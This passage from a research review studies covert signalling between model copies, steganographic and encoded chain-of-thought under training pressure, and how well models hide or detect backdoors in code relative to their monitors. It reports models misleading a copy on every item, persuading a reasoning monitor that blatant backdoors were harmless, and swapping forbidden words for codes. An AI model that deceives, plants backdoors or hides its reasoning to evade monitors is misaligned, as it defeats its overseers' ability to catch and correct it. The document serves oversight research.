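In a further test, the researchers told senders to mislead the receiver into choosing the wrong word, using 30 pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GPT-oss-120B had all solved in the ordinary game. In the concealed version, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its copy on all 30 pairs, compared with 40% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 23% for GPT-oss-120B. Steering a copy to the wrong word takes much the same skill as steering it to the right one, so the perfect score is not very surprising. It is still a warning for developers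 who use one copy of a model to check another, because the Gemini receiver was trying to choose the right word and was misled every time.

### Whether the skill follows general strength

DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger and generally stronger than DeepSeek V4 Flash. It did better than Flash when free to signal openly (98.33% to 79.67%) but worse under concealment (23.33% to 36.67%). A developer who judged the risk by general strength would have expected Pro to do better under concealment too.

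The reversal is less striking given the token limit. The sender had at most 2,500 tokens for its reasoning and descriptions together, and an unfinished answer counted as a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger model, often used all 2,500 reconsidering how to hide the signal. With more tokens, it might have matched or beaten the smaller model. Its low score shows that it could not conceal a signal quickly, which is a real weakness, but a developer could accidentally remove it by raising the limit on reasoning.

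In the other two families, the larger model did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. General strength therefore seems to help, but it does not reliably predict the results.

A developer who had tested only whether copies could cooperate openly would also have learned almost nothing about whether they could do it covertly. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within four percentage points of each other in the free version. Under concealment, their scores ranged from 64% down to 23.33%, and their ranking was exactly reversed.

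These results cannot show whether covert coordination is improving faster than general capability, because the tests, which ended in May 2026, covered only seven models from four companies, with no more than two from any one company.

### Copies of one model and mixed groups

Shirnin and Kudelya also paired senders with receivers from other companies, using the same 30 word pairs and the concealed version of the game. These are the scores after inspection, rounded to whole percentages:

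| Receiver | Gemini 3.1 Pro sends | GPT-oss-120B sends | Qwen 3.6 Plus sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 83 | 60 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53 | 67 | 100 |

The six mixed pairings average 62%, well above chance but far short of the 100% for copies of the same model. Copies score 100% because the researchers kept only word pairs that all three models had already solved with their own copies. Some of those successes were probably luck, since Qwen 3.6 Plus solved only 36.67% of the full set with its own copies, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A lucky success still counts towards Qwen's 100%, but it doesn't make a mixed pairing more likely to succeed. Copies probably do understand each other better than different models do, but by less than this table suggests.

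The questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham avoid that selection problem, and models from one family did agree more than the mixed group. But some of this advantage is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one model chooses Saturday night 80% of the time and Friday lunchtime 20% of the time, and another does the reverse. Two copies of either model match 68% of the time, while one copy of each matches only 32% of the time. In general, if *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the probabilities that two models choose option *j*, then

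Σ *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ ≤ ½ (Σ *p*ⱼ² + Σ *q*ⱼ²)

The left side is how often the two models match each other, and the right side is the average of how often each matches its own copies. If two different models choose independently and only need to pick the same option, they can therefore never match more often than that average. Copies have this advantage without needing any special understanding between them.

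The three Llama models, which are successive versions of about the same size, agreed with each other fairly well. If this holds more widely, developers could use an older model to help predict where copies of a newer one from the same family would converge, which would be useful for trusted monitoring.

The mixed pairings also suggest that a monitor's instructions matter a good deal. GPT-oss-120B was much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the concealed game, yet it correctly read Gemini's signals on 70% of the 30 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had let nearly all of Gemini's descriptions through in the main test. GPT-oss-120B is a different model and had easier pairs, but it had also been told that one of the two words was the target and that the text pointed to it. A monitor in ordinary use would first have to infer that the text was signaling a choice.

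## Whether training produces encoded reasoning

Prompted tests give only a lower bound on what a model can hide, because a model that fails might succeed with more help. Schulz describes how Emmons and colleagues gave models steadily more help in evading a monitor. The help started with an explanation of the monitoring, followed by suggested strategies, unmonitored space for planning, an automated search for better strategies and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. Models succeeded more often as the help increased, and the automated search found approaches that the human-written strategies had missed.

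Deliberate training can therefore raise the lower bound, but it remains a lower bound because the training may be too short, or a model may avoid the rewarded behaviour on purpose so that training never strengthens it. Unlike prompting, training experiments can also test whether the pressures of ordinary development would lead a model to encode its reasoning when nobody has asked it to.

### Penalising particular words

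Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when a developer trains a model not to write about cheating in its chain of thought, the model may stop writing about it but continue to cheat. The model might have moved that reasoning inside the network or kept writing it in other words, and their finding left open which had happened.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, looked for the second possibility in small models. They chose problems that the models solved better by writing out their reasoning, rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty whenever the reasoning contained a forbidden string:

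reward = score for the answer − penalty for forbidden strings

In one task, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to multiply two numbers. When the researchers forbade the multiplication sign, it wrote "times". When they forbade that word and several others, it used a different symbol. They then forbade about 70 alternatives, and the model found a character that looks almost the same as the original sign. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier account of this work, describes a logic puzzle in which the model misspelled the forbidden word. A human reader would easily understand all of these changes, but they got past a program that searched for exact strings.

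The second task produced something closer to a code. The same model was told which side of a coin was showing at the start and whether each later flip changed it, and had to name the final side. When "Heads" and "Tails" were forbidden, it wrote R and L instead. In other runs it settled on other pairs of letters, which also had no obvious connection to the words they replaced.

To test whether the model used the letters to reason, the researchers wrote the start of its working themselves. On 320 problems, the model was right 98% of the time, both when they wrote nothing and when they wrote only the label for the first flip. When they added R after the label on every problem, whether or not it was correct, accuracy fell to 56%, and when they added L instead, it fell to 55%. If the inserted letter was wrong on half the problems, the model must have followed a wrong letter nearly nine times in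 ten. This is strong evidence that it used the letters to keep track of the coin.

A third task tested whether the habit would spread to new cases. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and was penalized for using certain characters' names. It also used fewer names in stories with names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names and not just a list of substitutes. Almost as soon as the penalties began, it was replacing the new names with nicknames, initials and other stand-ins.

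It is much less certain that those stand-ins carried any reasoning, because Skaf and colleagues ran their causal test only on the coin flips. They point out that accuracy dipped when the model had almost stopped using names and recovered as the stand-ins spread, which is some evidence that the stand-ins helped. But the model was already fairly good at the task before training, and some of the examples look more like mistakes than encoded reasoning. In one, the model treats "Sharon" in the question as a typing error for "Samuel", another character, and answers a question about him. A stand-in that mixes up two characters can't help the model track what each of them knows.

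Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor can't detect it and the model depends on it. That definition is reasonable, but it is very easy to satisfy when the monitor only matches strings. A trusted language model that read R and L in an answer about coins would probably work out what they meant. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty on words can change the words without changing the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that a model can hide reasoning from a trusted model. The researchers also worry that a model penalised for something trivial, such as swearing, might later use what it had learned to hide something dangerous. That would be a much bigger step than going from some names to other names, as in the experiment.

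Even the coin-flip code was hard to find. Only one of the three final runs found it within six hours of training, even though the researchers had adjusted many settings and delayed the penalties until the model could do the task. The model learned faster when the prompt suggested a code or when the researchers added ready-made solutions to the training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model already shows occasionally, so it can do little if the model never tries a useful code.

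*Some negative steganography results* had earlier reported the same obstacle. Its experiments were meant to train a model to write reviews from which a classifier could tell whether a secret colour was red or blue. The classifier did no better than chance, except when preliminary training had scattered colour-related words through some of the reviews. The model then learned to use those words more often, and the classifier learned to identify the colour from them.

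### Rewarding reasoning that nobody can read

Replacing two words is far simpler than reasoning in a private language. In *Training Qwen 1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), Fabien Roger tried to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in such a language. The model was rewarded for solving mathematics problems and for writing reasoning that looked like neither mathematics nor English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the reasoning's illegibility on a sliding scale, so that the model would get credit for partial progress. The text didn't have to look innocent, which should have made the task easier than steganography.

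The model first cheated by writing a long stretch of gibberish followed by ordinary working, and the rater gave the whole text a high score for illegibility. Roger then told the rater to find the lines that looked most like mathematics and judge those. With this stricter rater, the model wrote similar gibberish for every problem, and its accuracy never came close to that of a model reasoning legibly. In a run with a weaker reward for illegibility, the model kept writing readable mathematics.

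The longest training run lasted about 4,000 steps, or about four million attempted solutions. Roger trained against the stricter rater for ten times as long as the model had needed to cheat the simple one. He still advises considerable caution about the result, because the model was weak, the training was small by industry standards and he hadn't tried many settings. A better starting point or much more computing power might have given a different result.

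### Training against a monitor that can read

Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) describes an experiment with a far more capable model and more realistic monitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved programming-contest problems while trying to put a subtle backdoor in each solution. Anthropic first trained the model on its own reasoning, reworded to sound more innocent, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions with working backdoors that a monitor missed. The monitors were prompted copies of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

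The model could reason for anything from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Anthropic took the solutions that passed the contest's tests and counted how many contained a working backdoor that the monitor had missed. If this share rose as the model reasoned for longer, the reasoning was helping. Anthropic set the monitors to flag 1% of honest solutions by mistake, and trained a separate version of the model against each of three arrangements:

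| Monitor in training | What it read | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor | The finished code, without comments | More success with almost every doubling |
| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning and the code | An early gain, then little change |
| Both together, with either able to raise the alarm | The same as above | No gain |

The version trained against the reasoning monitor seems to have persuaded it that the backdoors were harmless. They were often blatant, but the model's reasoning excused them, for example as a way to handle unusual inputs. The output monitor, which never saw these excuses, caught the backdoors. This is early arrival of a sort, since a model far from superhuman and only modestly more capable than its monitor learned to get past it, even though the monitor read everything the model wrote. But the model did this through persuasion in plain English,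 not encoded reasoning.

The version trained against both monitors tests for encoded reasoning, because it could improve its backdoors only by reasoning about them in innocent-looking text. It never learned to do this, and its results hardly changed during training. Leaving out the preliminary training on reworded examples made no difference. When Anthropic let the output monitor read the comments in the code, the model went back to persuasion.

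Anthropic measured only whether written reasoning helped, so the result doesn't cover backdoors that a model could plan without writing anything down. The result also depends on having a competent monitor. Anthropic repeated the experiment with the smaller, older Claude 3 Haiku as the monitor, but Haiku was too weak to give interesting results, presumably because the model being monitored could evade it easily. This is a concern for developers whose only trusted model is several generations old.

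In the LessWrong comments on *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, one reader pointed out that the monitor's instructions contained much of the prompt that had told the model to misbehave, whereas a real monitor would have to look for many kinds of trouble without knowing which to expect. The same reader argued that backdoors are easier to spot than behaviour that could have an innocent explanation, such as deliberately doing a task badly. Both are good reasons to think the experiment made hiding look harder than it is. But the model had practised against the same monitors and on the same kind of task that Anthropic later used to test it, an advantage a scheming model would rarely have.

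Other studies suggest that stronger training pressure can teach models to hide their reasoning, but that their performance suffers. Schulz summarizes the work by Emmons and colleagues as showing that enough reinforcement learning let a model evade its monitor completely. Anthropic describes the same study as showing that a model can learn to omit particular intermediate results from its working on a mathematics question, with some loss of performance. The two accounts are compatible if the model evaded the monitor by giving up some useful reasoning. Anthropic also cites an experiment by Stickland and colleagues, who trained models to reason in cipher and saw success on honest tasks fall from 66.6% to 37.6%.

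Anthropic concludes that subtle reasoning is very unlikely to appear in current models unless someone deliberately trains for it. It does not claim that training against reasoning monitors is safe, because its experiment used several orders of magnitude less computing power than commercial training does. This difference in scale also weakens the first conclusion. A short period of deliberate pressure did not produce subtle reasoning, but commercial training applies weaker pressures for much longer, and we can't infer from the experiment what those would do.

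### Pressures that nobody aims at the reasoning

Roger's other experiment used a model that had been through large-scale training of this kind, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes how he tested it for a hidden code in its phrasing. A model might, for example, use a numbered list to mean yes and a bulleted list to mean no, then refer back to the list format later in its reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning should destroy such a code.

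Roger collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He then trained one copy of the base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the originals and another on the reworded versions. The two copies were about equally accurate on a standard set of mathematics problems. A copy trained to answer with no reasoning did poorly, and so did one trained to count to 3,000 before answering. The model therefore needed the content of its reasoning, and rewording preserved that content.

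A second way of rewording, which handled the text in pieces and gave a less consistent style, did lower accuracy, especially in smaller models. That could mean the rewording had destroyed a code, but small models may also find inconsistent text harder to learn from. Roger also tried deleting one word in five at random. This hurt accuracy badly, but by about the same amount whether or not Claude had reworded the text first, so the test doesn't settle whether the original text contained a code.

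Rewording would probably preserve a code carried by the choice of what to say, as it did in the tests by Anwar and colleagues, and it may miss part of a code carried by the phrasing. If it scrambled only a fifth of the code, and accuracy fell in proportion, the whole code could contribute up to five times the small difference in accuracy that Roger measured. The test also covered only mathematics, where there is no obvious reason for a model to hide anything. It is still the best of these experiments for judging the effects of commercial training up to early 2025, and Roger found no sign that rewards for correct answers had produced a hidden code.

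Penalties on a model's final answers are another possible source of trouble. Many developers avoid training directly on the chain of thought, but all of them train the answers. Schulz describes work by Marks and colleagues on what they call feedback spillover, in which a penalty on the answer also changes the reasoning. This can happen in two ways:

- A model that mentions something in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in its answer. Penalising the answer therefore also discourages the reasoning that led to it.
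- The same network writes both texts. Training it to avoid a subject in one can make it avoid the subject in the other.

For example, developers might penalise a model for mentioning in its answers that it had cheated. It could then stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning too, and still cheat. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would remove the effect of shared weights. Schulz says it remains unclear whether spillover could produce encoded reasoning. In the effect that Marks and colleagues describe, the model stops mentioning a subject. That may be just as bad as encoded reasoning for a monitor that relies on the model to mention its plans, but it should matter less when the model has to write a plan down to carry it out.

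Schulz also points to a pressure that exists even without training on the reasoning. Developers read the reasoning to find misbehaviour and fix what they find, so over time the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind that doesn't show up there.

### When only the answer counts

Rewards for correct answers alone should give a model no reason to disguise its reasoning. They also give it no reason to depend on that reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this on 40 kinds of puzzle in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They cut the model's reasoning short at each token and checked how likely it already was to give its eventual answer. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference from the probability at the end:

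CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

*T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning, *p*ₖ is the probability of the eventual answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 20% throughout the first half of its reasoning and 90% in the second half. Each token in the first half contributes about 0.4 bits and the rest contribute nothing, so the CIR is about 0.2. If the probability is 90% throughout, the CIR is zero because the reasoning made no difference.

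Training with outcome rewards generally made the model more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, meaning the model had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. CIR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers also measured sufficiency, which is how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, for instance, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague outline of the steps.

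The problem here is unverbalised reasoning rather than encoded reasoning. Encoded reasoning would produce high CIR with low sufficiency, because the model would rely on text that an outside reader could not understand. But in these experiments, changes that raised one measure generally raised the other.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer these puzzles without writing out any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model did about as well as when it was trained with reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 percentage points. This suggests that the model mostly did not rely on its written reasoning when it could solve a task without it. The result supports the argument that a monitor can rely on the chain of thought only when a task is too hard for the model to do silently.

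The researchers found two remedies. The first, tested on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, was to train the model on 64 examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, average CIR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The second remedy was to add CIR or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Rewarding CIR alone carries some risk in a more capable model, because it would reinforce any text the model depended on, including encoded text. Rewarding sufficiency at least requires that another model can use the reasoning.

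### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the task explains why some of these experiments produced encoded reasoning and others didn't better than model size does. Skaf and colleagues succeeded with models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, while Anthropic failed with one of the leading models of its day. In the coin task, the model needed only two new symbols, one for each side of the coin. Its penalty shrank each time it left out a forbidden word, so training could reach the code in small steps.

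To encode its reasoning, Roger's model had to replace much of the language of mathematics. Anthropic, which included his results in an appendix, suggests that a model doesn't get there in small steps. A model that makes its reasoning only partly unreadable may lose accuracy and still get caught just as often, so training discourages it from starting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faced the same difficulty, and its text also had to look innocent to a language model that understood programming.

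The positive and negative results can therefore both be right. Penalties can easily change the words a model uses to reason, but hiding useful reasoning from a competent reader is much harder, and none of the experiments above achieved it. In 2026, however, Schulz and colleagues had more success training models to hide their reasoning than only prompting them to.

Size may still matter by affecting what a model can do before training starts. Karpov found almost no steganographic reasoning in recent models, but GPT-5.5 could keep a hidden record and use it when the cover task was favourable. Reinforcement learning on a model like that would have occasional successes to strengthen, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had none. The negative results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

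The field still lacks a controlled experiment on a current frontier model with as much reinforcement learning as developers use in practice. The experiment would train several copies of one model, some with rewards for correct answers only, some with added penalties on the final answers, and some with penalties on the reasoning itself. The tasks would have to be too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that played no part in the training would then read the results, and a causal test like the one on the coin flips would show whether the text still carried the reasoning. Schulz notes that nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the pressure in such an experiment with that in ordinary training, so the experiment would also have to vary the size of each penalty.

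Training accidents are a poor substitute for controlled experiments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has more than once trained against its models' chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models could inherit the habit if their training starts from the affected models' reasoning. But without an otherwise identical model trained without the mistake, it is very hard to tell what the mistake changed. The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is similarly hard to explain because it has several possible causes.

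## Backdoored code and the size of the effective gap

Estimating the effective gap requires testing many models, each as both evader and detector, and comparing both skills with general capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues made the first attempt in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (April 2025). They had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. In one game, the evader had to get a backdoor past a model inspecting the code.

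### Hiding and spotting on one scale

The study borrows its scale from chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for its results as an evader and one for its results as a detector. The detector's chance of winning is

P(detector wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_H is the evader's rating, E_G is the detector's, and the difference E_H − E_G is the effective gap. With equal ratings, the detector wins half the time. Every 400 points of gap multiplies the evader's odds of winning by ten, so a detector 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

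The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These are also Elo ratings, so the nominal gap is in similar units, which differ from those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and the researchers accept that the measure is imperfect.

They then related skill at a game to general capability with a curve in three parts. Below a certain level of general capability, a model can't play the game at all and its rating stays at a floor, like a toddler's at chess. Above that threshold, its rating rises in a straight line. Once it plays perfectly, its rating reaches a ceiling, as it would for any competent adult at noughts and crosses. If *g* is general capability, *g*₁ is the threshold and *g*₂ is the point where the ceiling begins, then

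- E(*g*) = floor, when *g* is at most *g*₁
- E(*g*) = floor + α(*g* − *g*₁), when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- E(*g*) = ceiling, when *g* is at least *g*₂

The slope α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general capability. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game, where the stronger models found the winning strategy and could not improve further. For the four main games, the researchers fitted a floor or a ceiling only where the data justified one.

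On this picture, evasion can arrive early in two ways. It may have a lower threshold than detection, which gives evaders a constant head start as long as both skills then rise at the same rate. Or it may have a steeper slope, meaning that evasion skill rises faster than detection skill (claim (c)), in which case the evaders' advantage grows with every generation of models.

### More backdoors, not better-hidden ones

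In the code game, the evader received one of 225 competition-level Python programs and had to add a subtle backdoor. It won if the program still passed its ordinary tests, gave a wrong answer on an input the evader had chosen, and got past the detector. The evader had five attempts to meet the first two conditions and lost if all five failed. If one succeeded, the researchers removed all comments from the code and asked the detector five times whether it contained a backdoor, taking the majority answer.

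The evader's rating rose steeply with general capability, while the detector's barely changed. Engels and colleagues call this pattern concerning, and taken alone it clearly supports claim (c). But stronger evaders won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

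A model can raise its rating a great deal by producing working backdoors more often, even if it hides them no better. Suppose a weak model produces a working backdoor for 20% of the programs and the detector misses half of those backdoors, so the model wins 10% of its games. A stronger model produces one for 80% of the programs and the detector again misses half, so it wins 40%. Its odds of winning are six times better, which corresponds to 311 Elo points. The stronger model could gain only another 70 points this way, because it would win 50% of its games if it produced a working backdoor for every program and the detector still missed half.

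The experiment is therefore weak evidence that skill at concealment arrives early. The weaker models lacked ordinary programming ability, which general benchmarks measure fairly well. The evader's rating is still a reasonable measure of the danger, because a developer whose model writes four times as many working backdoors has four times as many to catch, however well hidden they are.

The detectors also had the advantage overall. Even the strongest evaders did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest detectors, although one of ChatGPT-4o's backdoors got past all but three detectors. But the rules didn't penalize false alarms, so a detector that called every program suspicious would never lose. In its backdoor experiment, Anthropic allowed its monitors to flag only 1% of honest solutions, which is much closer to what a developer could tolerate.

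Engels and colleagues point out that their backdoors were often obvious to people, because the backdoors only had to pass automated tests. Real attacks can be spread over several files or depend on how one program interacts with another. A stronger model might have a larger advantage in such attacks, since it would have more places to hide a flaw, but the experiment can't show whether this is true.

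### Games in which the detector gains more

The other three games favour the detector as models improve. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. Models with greater general capability were better both at deceiving the other players in conversation and at catching the deceiver, but the villagers' ratings rose faster than the Mafia player's.

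In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question and a third judges between them. The debaters count as the evaders. On three of the four question sets, the judge's rating rose with general capability while the debaters' stayed flat. On the fourth, neither changed much. The researchers had expected the debaters' ratings to be flat because of the adversarial format. Persuasiveness can help a model argue for the truth as well as for a falsehood, so an increase on both sides need not mislead the judge. When a model submits code to a developer, there is no opposing model to argue against it.

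The last game, Wargames, is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The monitor's rating rose with general capability, while the escaping AI's rating barely changed. But a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided what happened after each move, and the researchers warn that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

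Three of the four games therefore count against the idea that evasion generally improves faster than detection. The exception is the game most like the work a trusted model would do, but its result comes largely from programming skill.

The study also estimates that, at a nominal gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% for backdoored code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. Even the Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four estimates are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for ChatGPT-4o.

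### What a gap of 200 points can mean

Under the formula, a nominal gap can be badly misleading. Suppose an untrusted model is 200 points ahead of its monitor in general capability, and each point of general capability adds one point to a model's skill at detecting. Suppose also that a model as capable as the monitor would be equally good at evading and detecting. The numbers are invented, and each of the last three rows changes one assumption.

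| Assumption about evasion | Effective gap | Detector's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same slope and same start as detection | 200 | 24% |
| Slope of 1.5 | 300 | 15% |
| Starts 200 points ahead | 400 | 9% |
| Starts 200 points behind | 0 | 50% |

The same nominal gap can give detection rates from 9% to 50%. If evasion starts 200 points ahead, a developer would need a monitor as capable as the untrusted model to bring the detection rate back to 24%.

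These detection rates are for a single backdoor, and a model trying to do serious damage might need several. If detections were independent, ten backdoors would all escape 6% of the time at a detection rate of 24%, and 39% of the time at 9%. Detections probably wouldn't be independent, since a monitor that misses one flaw is likely to miss similar ones, so the chance of all ten escaping would be higher at both rates.

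A steeper slope also makes the danger grow as models improve, even if the nominal gap stays the same. Suppose the developer replaces each model with one 400 points more capable, which leaves the nominal gap at 200. With an evasion slope of 1.5, the effective gap grows from 300 to 500 and the detection rate falls from 15% to 5%. With equal slopes and a head start of 200, the detection rate would have stayed at 9%. A developer who followed a rule such as "never use a monitor more than 200 points behind" would therefore be no worse off after the upgrade if evasion only had a head start, but much worse off if it had a steeper slope.

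The gap also depends on whether detection or evasion reaches its ceiling first. If detection does, better monitors bring no improvement while evasion keeps rising, but if evasion does, stronger monitors gradually catch up. None of the backdoor results establishes either ceiling for modern software, which is much larger than a competition program.

Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of monitors could bridge a large gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With equal slopes and starts, one step of 200 points succeeds 24% of the time, while two steps of 100 points succeed 36% of the time each and 13% of the time together. But if the nominal gap is 1,000 points and evasion starts 700 points behind detection, one step succeeds 15% of the time and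 two steps of 500 points both succeed 58% of the time. In the researchers' calculations with equal slopes, chains never helped when the evader had the advantage over a detector of equal general capability, so developers would lose this remedy too if evasion arrives early.

### Newer evidence on writing and spotting flaws

The 14 models all date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the backdoor game with 2026 models. Recent studies measure how well models spot flaws and how often they write them by accident, but provide much less evidence about how well models write flaws on purpose.

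Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tested whether models could detect backdoors that the company had hidden in large compiled programs, which people can't easily read. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 37% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 49%. That is an improvement of about 85 Elo points in one generation, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the difference is about four tasks at most. Claude Opus models had also improved at hiding digits across the generations up to 4.5. The two sets of results share only Opus 4.5 and use different tasks, so they can't show which skill is ahead.

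A detector can also be right for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, compared their automatic code reviewer with a commercial one on 31 malicious changes to software. The two blocked nearly the same number, but the researchers' reviewer identified 1.38 times as many of the actual flaws. A reviewer that blocks a malicious change over an unrelated defect may approve the change once somebody fixes that defect. A detector in the backdoor game of 2025 only had to flag that a program contained a backdoor, so its rating may overstate how well it could identify the backdoor itself.

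The best recent measurements of how well models spot flaws in code concern accidental flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models on 265 past code changes that had introduced security flaws into nine widely used projects, including the web browser Firefox. The models weren't told what to look for and got credit only for explaining a flaw's cause. Grok 4.6 found the most flaws, 78.1%, followed by GPT-6 sol with 76.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, GPT-5.6 sol 55.8% and MiniMax M3, the weakest, 32.5%.

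With the same setup, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. If the flaws are treated as a single opponent of fixed strength, that is a gain of about 160 Elo points in detection. A developer who used GPT-5.6 sol to monitor GPT-6 sol would lose those points, however good the newer model was at hiding flaws. GPT-6 luna found almost exactly as many flaws as GPT-5.6 sol, and cost about two cents per review, against 74 cents for GPT-5.6 sol and 60 cents for GPT-6 sol. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that detection skill reaches cheap models fairly quickly, but a developer can't automatically trust a newer model.

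The leading models were ahead mainly on difficult flaws. Nearly every model found at least nine in ten of the easy ones. Of the flaws that few other models found, each of the top four found about half, while the others found at most one in five. A model hiding a backdoor would presumably use the difficult kind, which weaker monitors are most likely to miss. Adding more monitors would help only to a limited extent, because all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been independent.

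In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that did contain the flaw, but gave the wrong explanation. In trusted monitoring, such a report could prompt a person to check the file. But the models also named a file that had contained the flaw in more than nine out of ten non-empty reports on repaired versions, so these reports do little to help a developer tell flawed code from repaired code. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms directly, because the repaired code may contain other flaws.

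The result also depends on the software around the model. One security tool lowered GPT-5.6 sol's score by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported finding nothing. Another raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points, at much greater cost. A detection score therefore measures a model and its tools together, and the same is surely true of an evasion score.

Accidental flaws also matter because they make deliberate ones harder to detect. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave 11 models 212 real programming tasks. In each case, a human programmer's original solution had contained a defect that someone repaired later, typically after about three months. The models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. So about three-quarters of their apparently successful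 solutions failed the tests for that defect. When the researchers described the defect, the models dealt with it 91.2% of the time, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

Nobody asked these models to sabotage anything. If their honest work so often contains defects that pass review, a defect found by a monitor is weak evidence of intent. A saboteur may then need no special skill at concealment, because its flaw only has to look like one of the many ordinary mistakes. A test of how cleverly models hide things wouldn't detect this kind of early arrival, and the problem would shrink as honest code improved.

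Writing and spotting don't always improve together, either. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave 12 models competition problems with faulty solutions that passed some of the official tests. The models had to produce an input that exposed the fault. In one version, they knew that the solution was faulty, and in another they first had to decide whether it was. These are the results for six of the models, in percentages, beside how often each solved the problems itself:

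| Model | Solved the problem | Exposed a known fault | Decided there was a fault and exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 67.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 26.0 | 15.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was easily the best programmer, but Claude Opus 4.6 and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much better at discovering faults, so a developer who chose a monitor by its programming score would choose badly here. Across all 12 models, though, the two skills mostly rise together, with some large exceptions. In Bansal and colleagues' figures, the correlation between solving problems and exposing faults is about 0.8 when the models know there is a fault and about 0.7 when they don't. These correlations are too high to support the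 paper's conclusion that finding faults "does not scale with general coding ability".

### How far one general ability explains the differences

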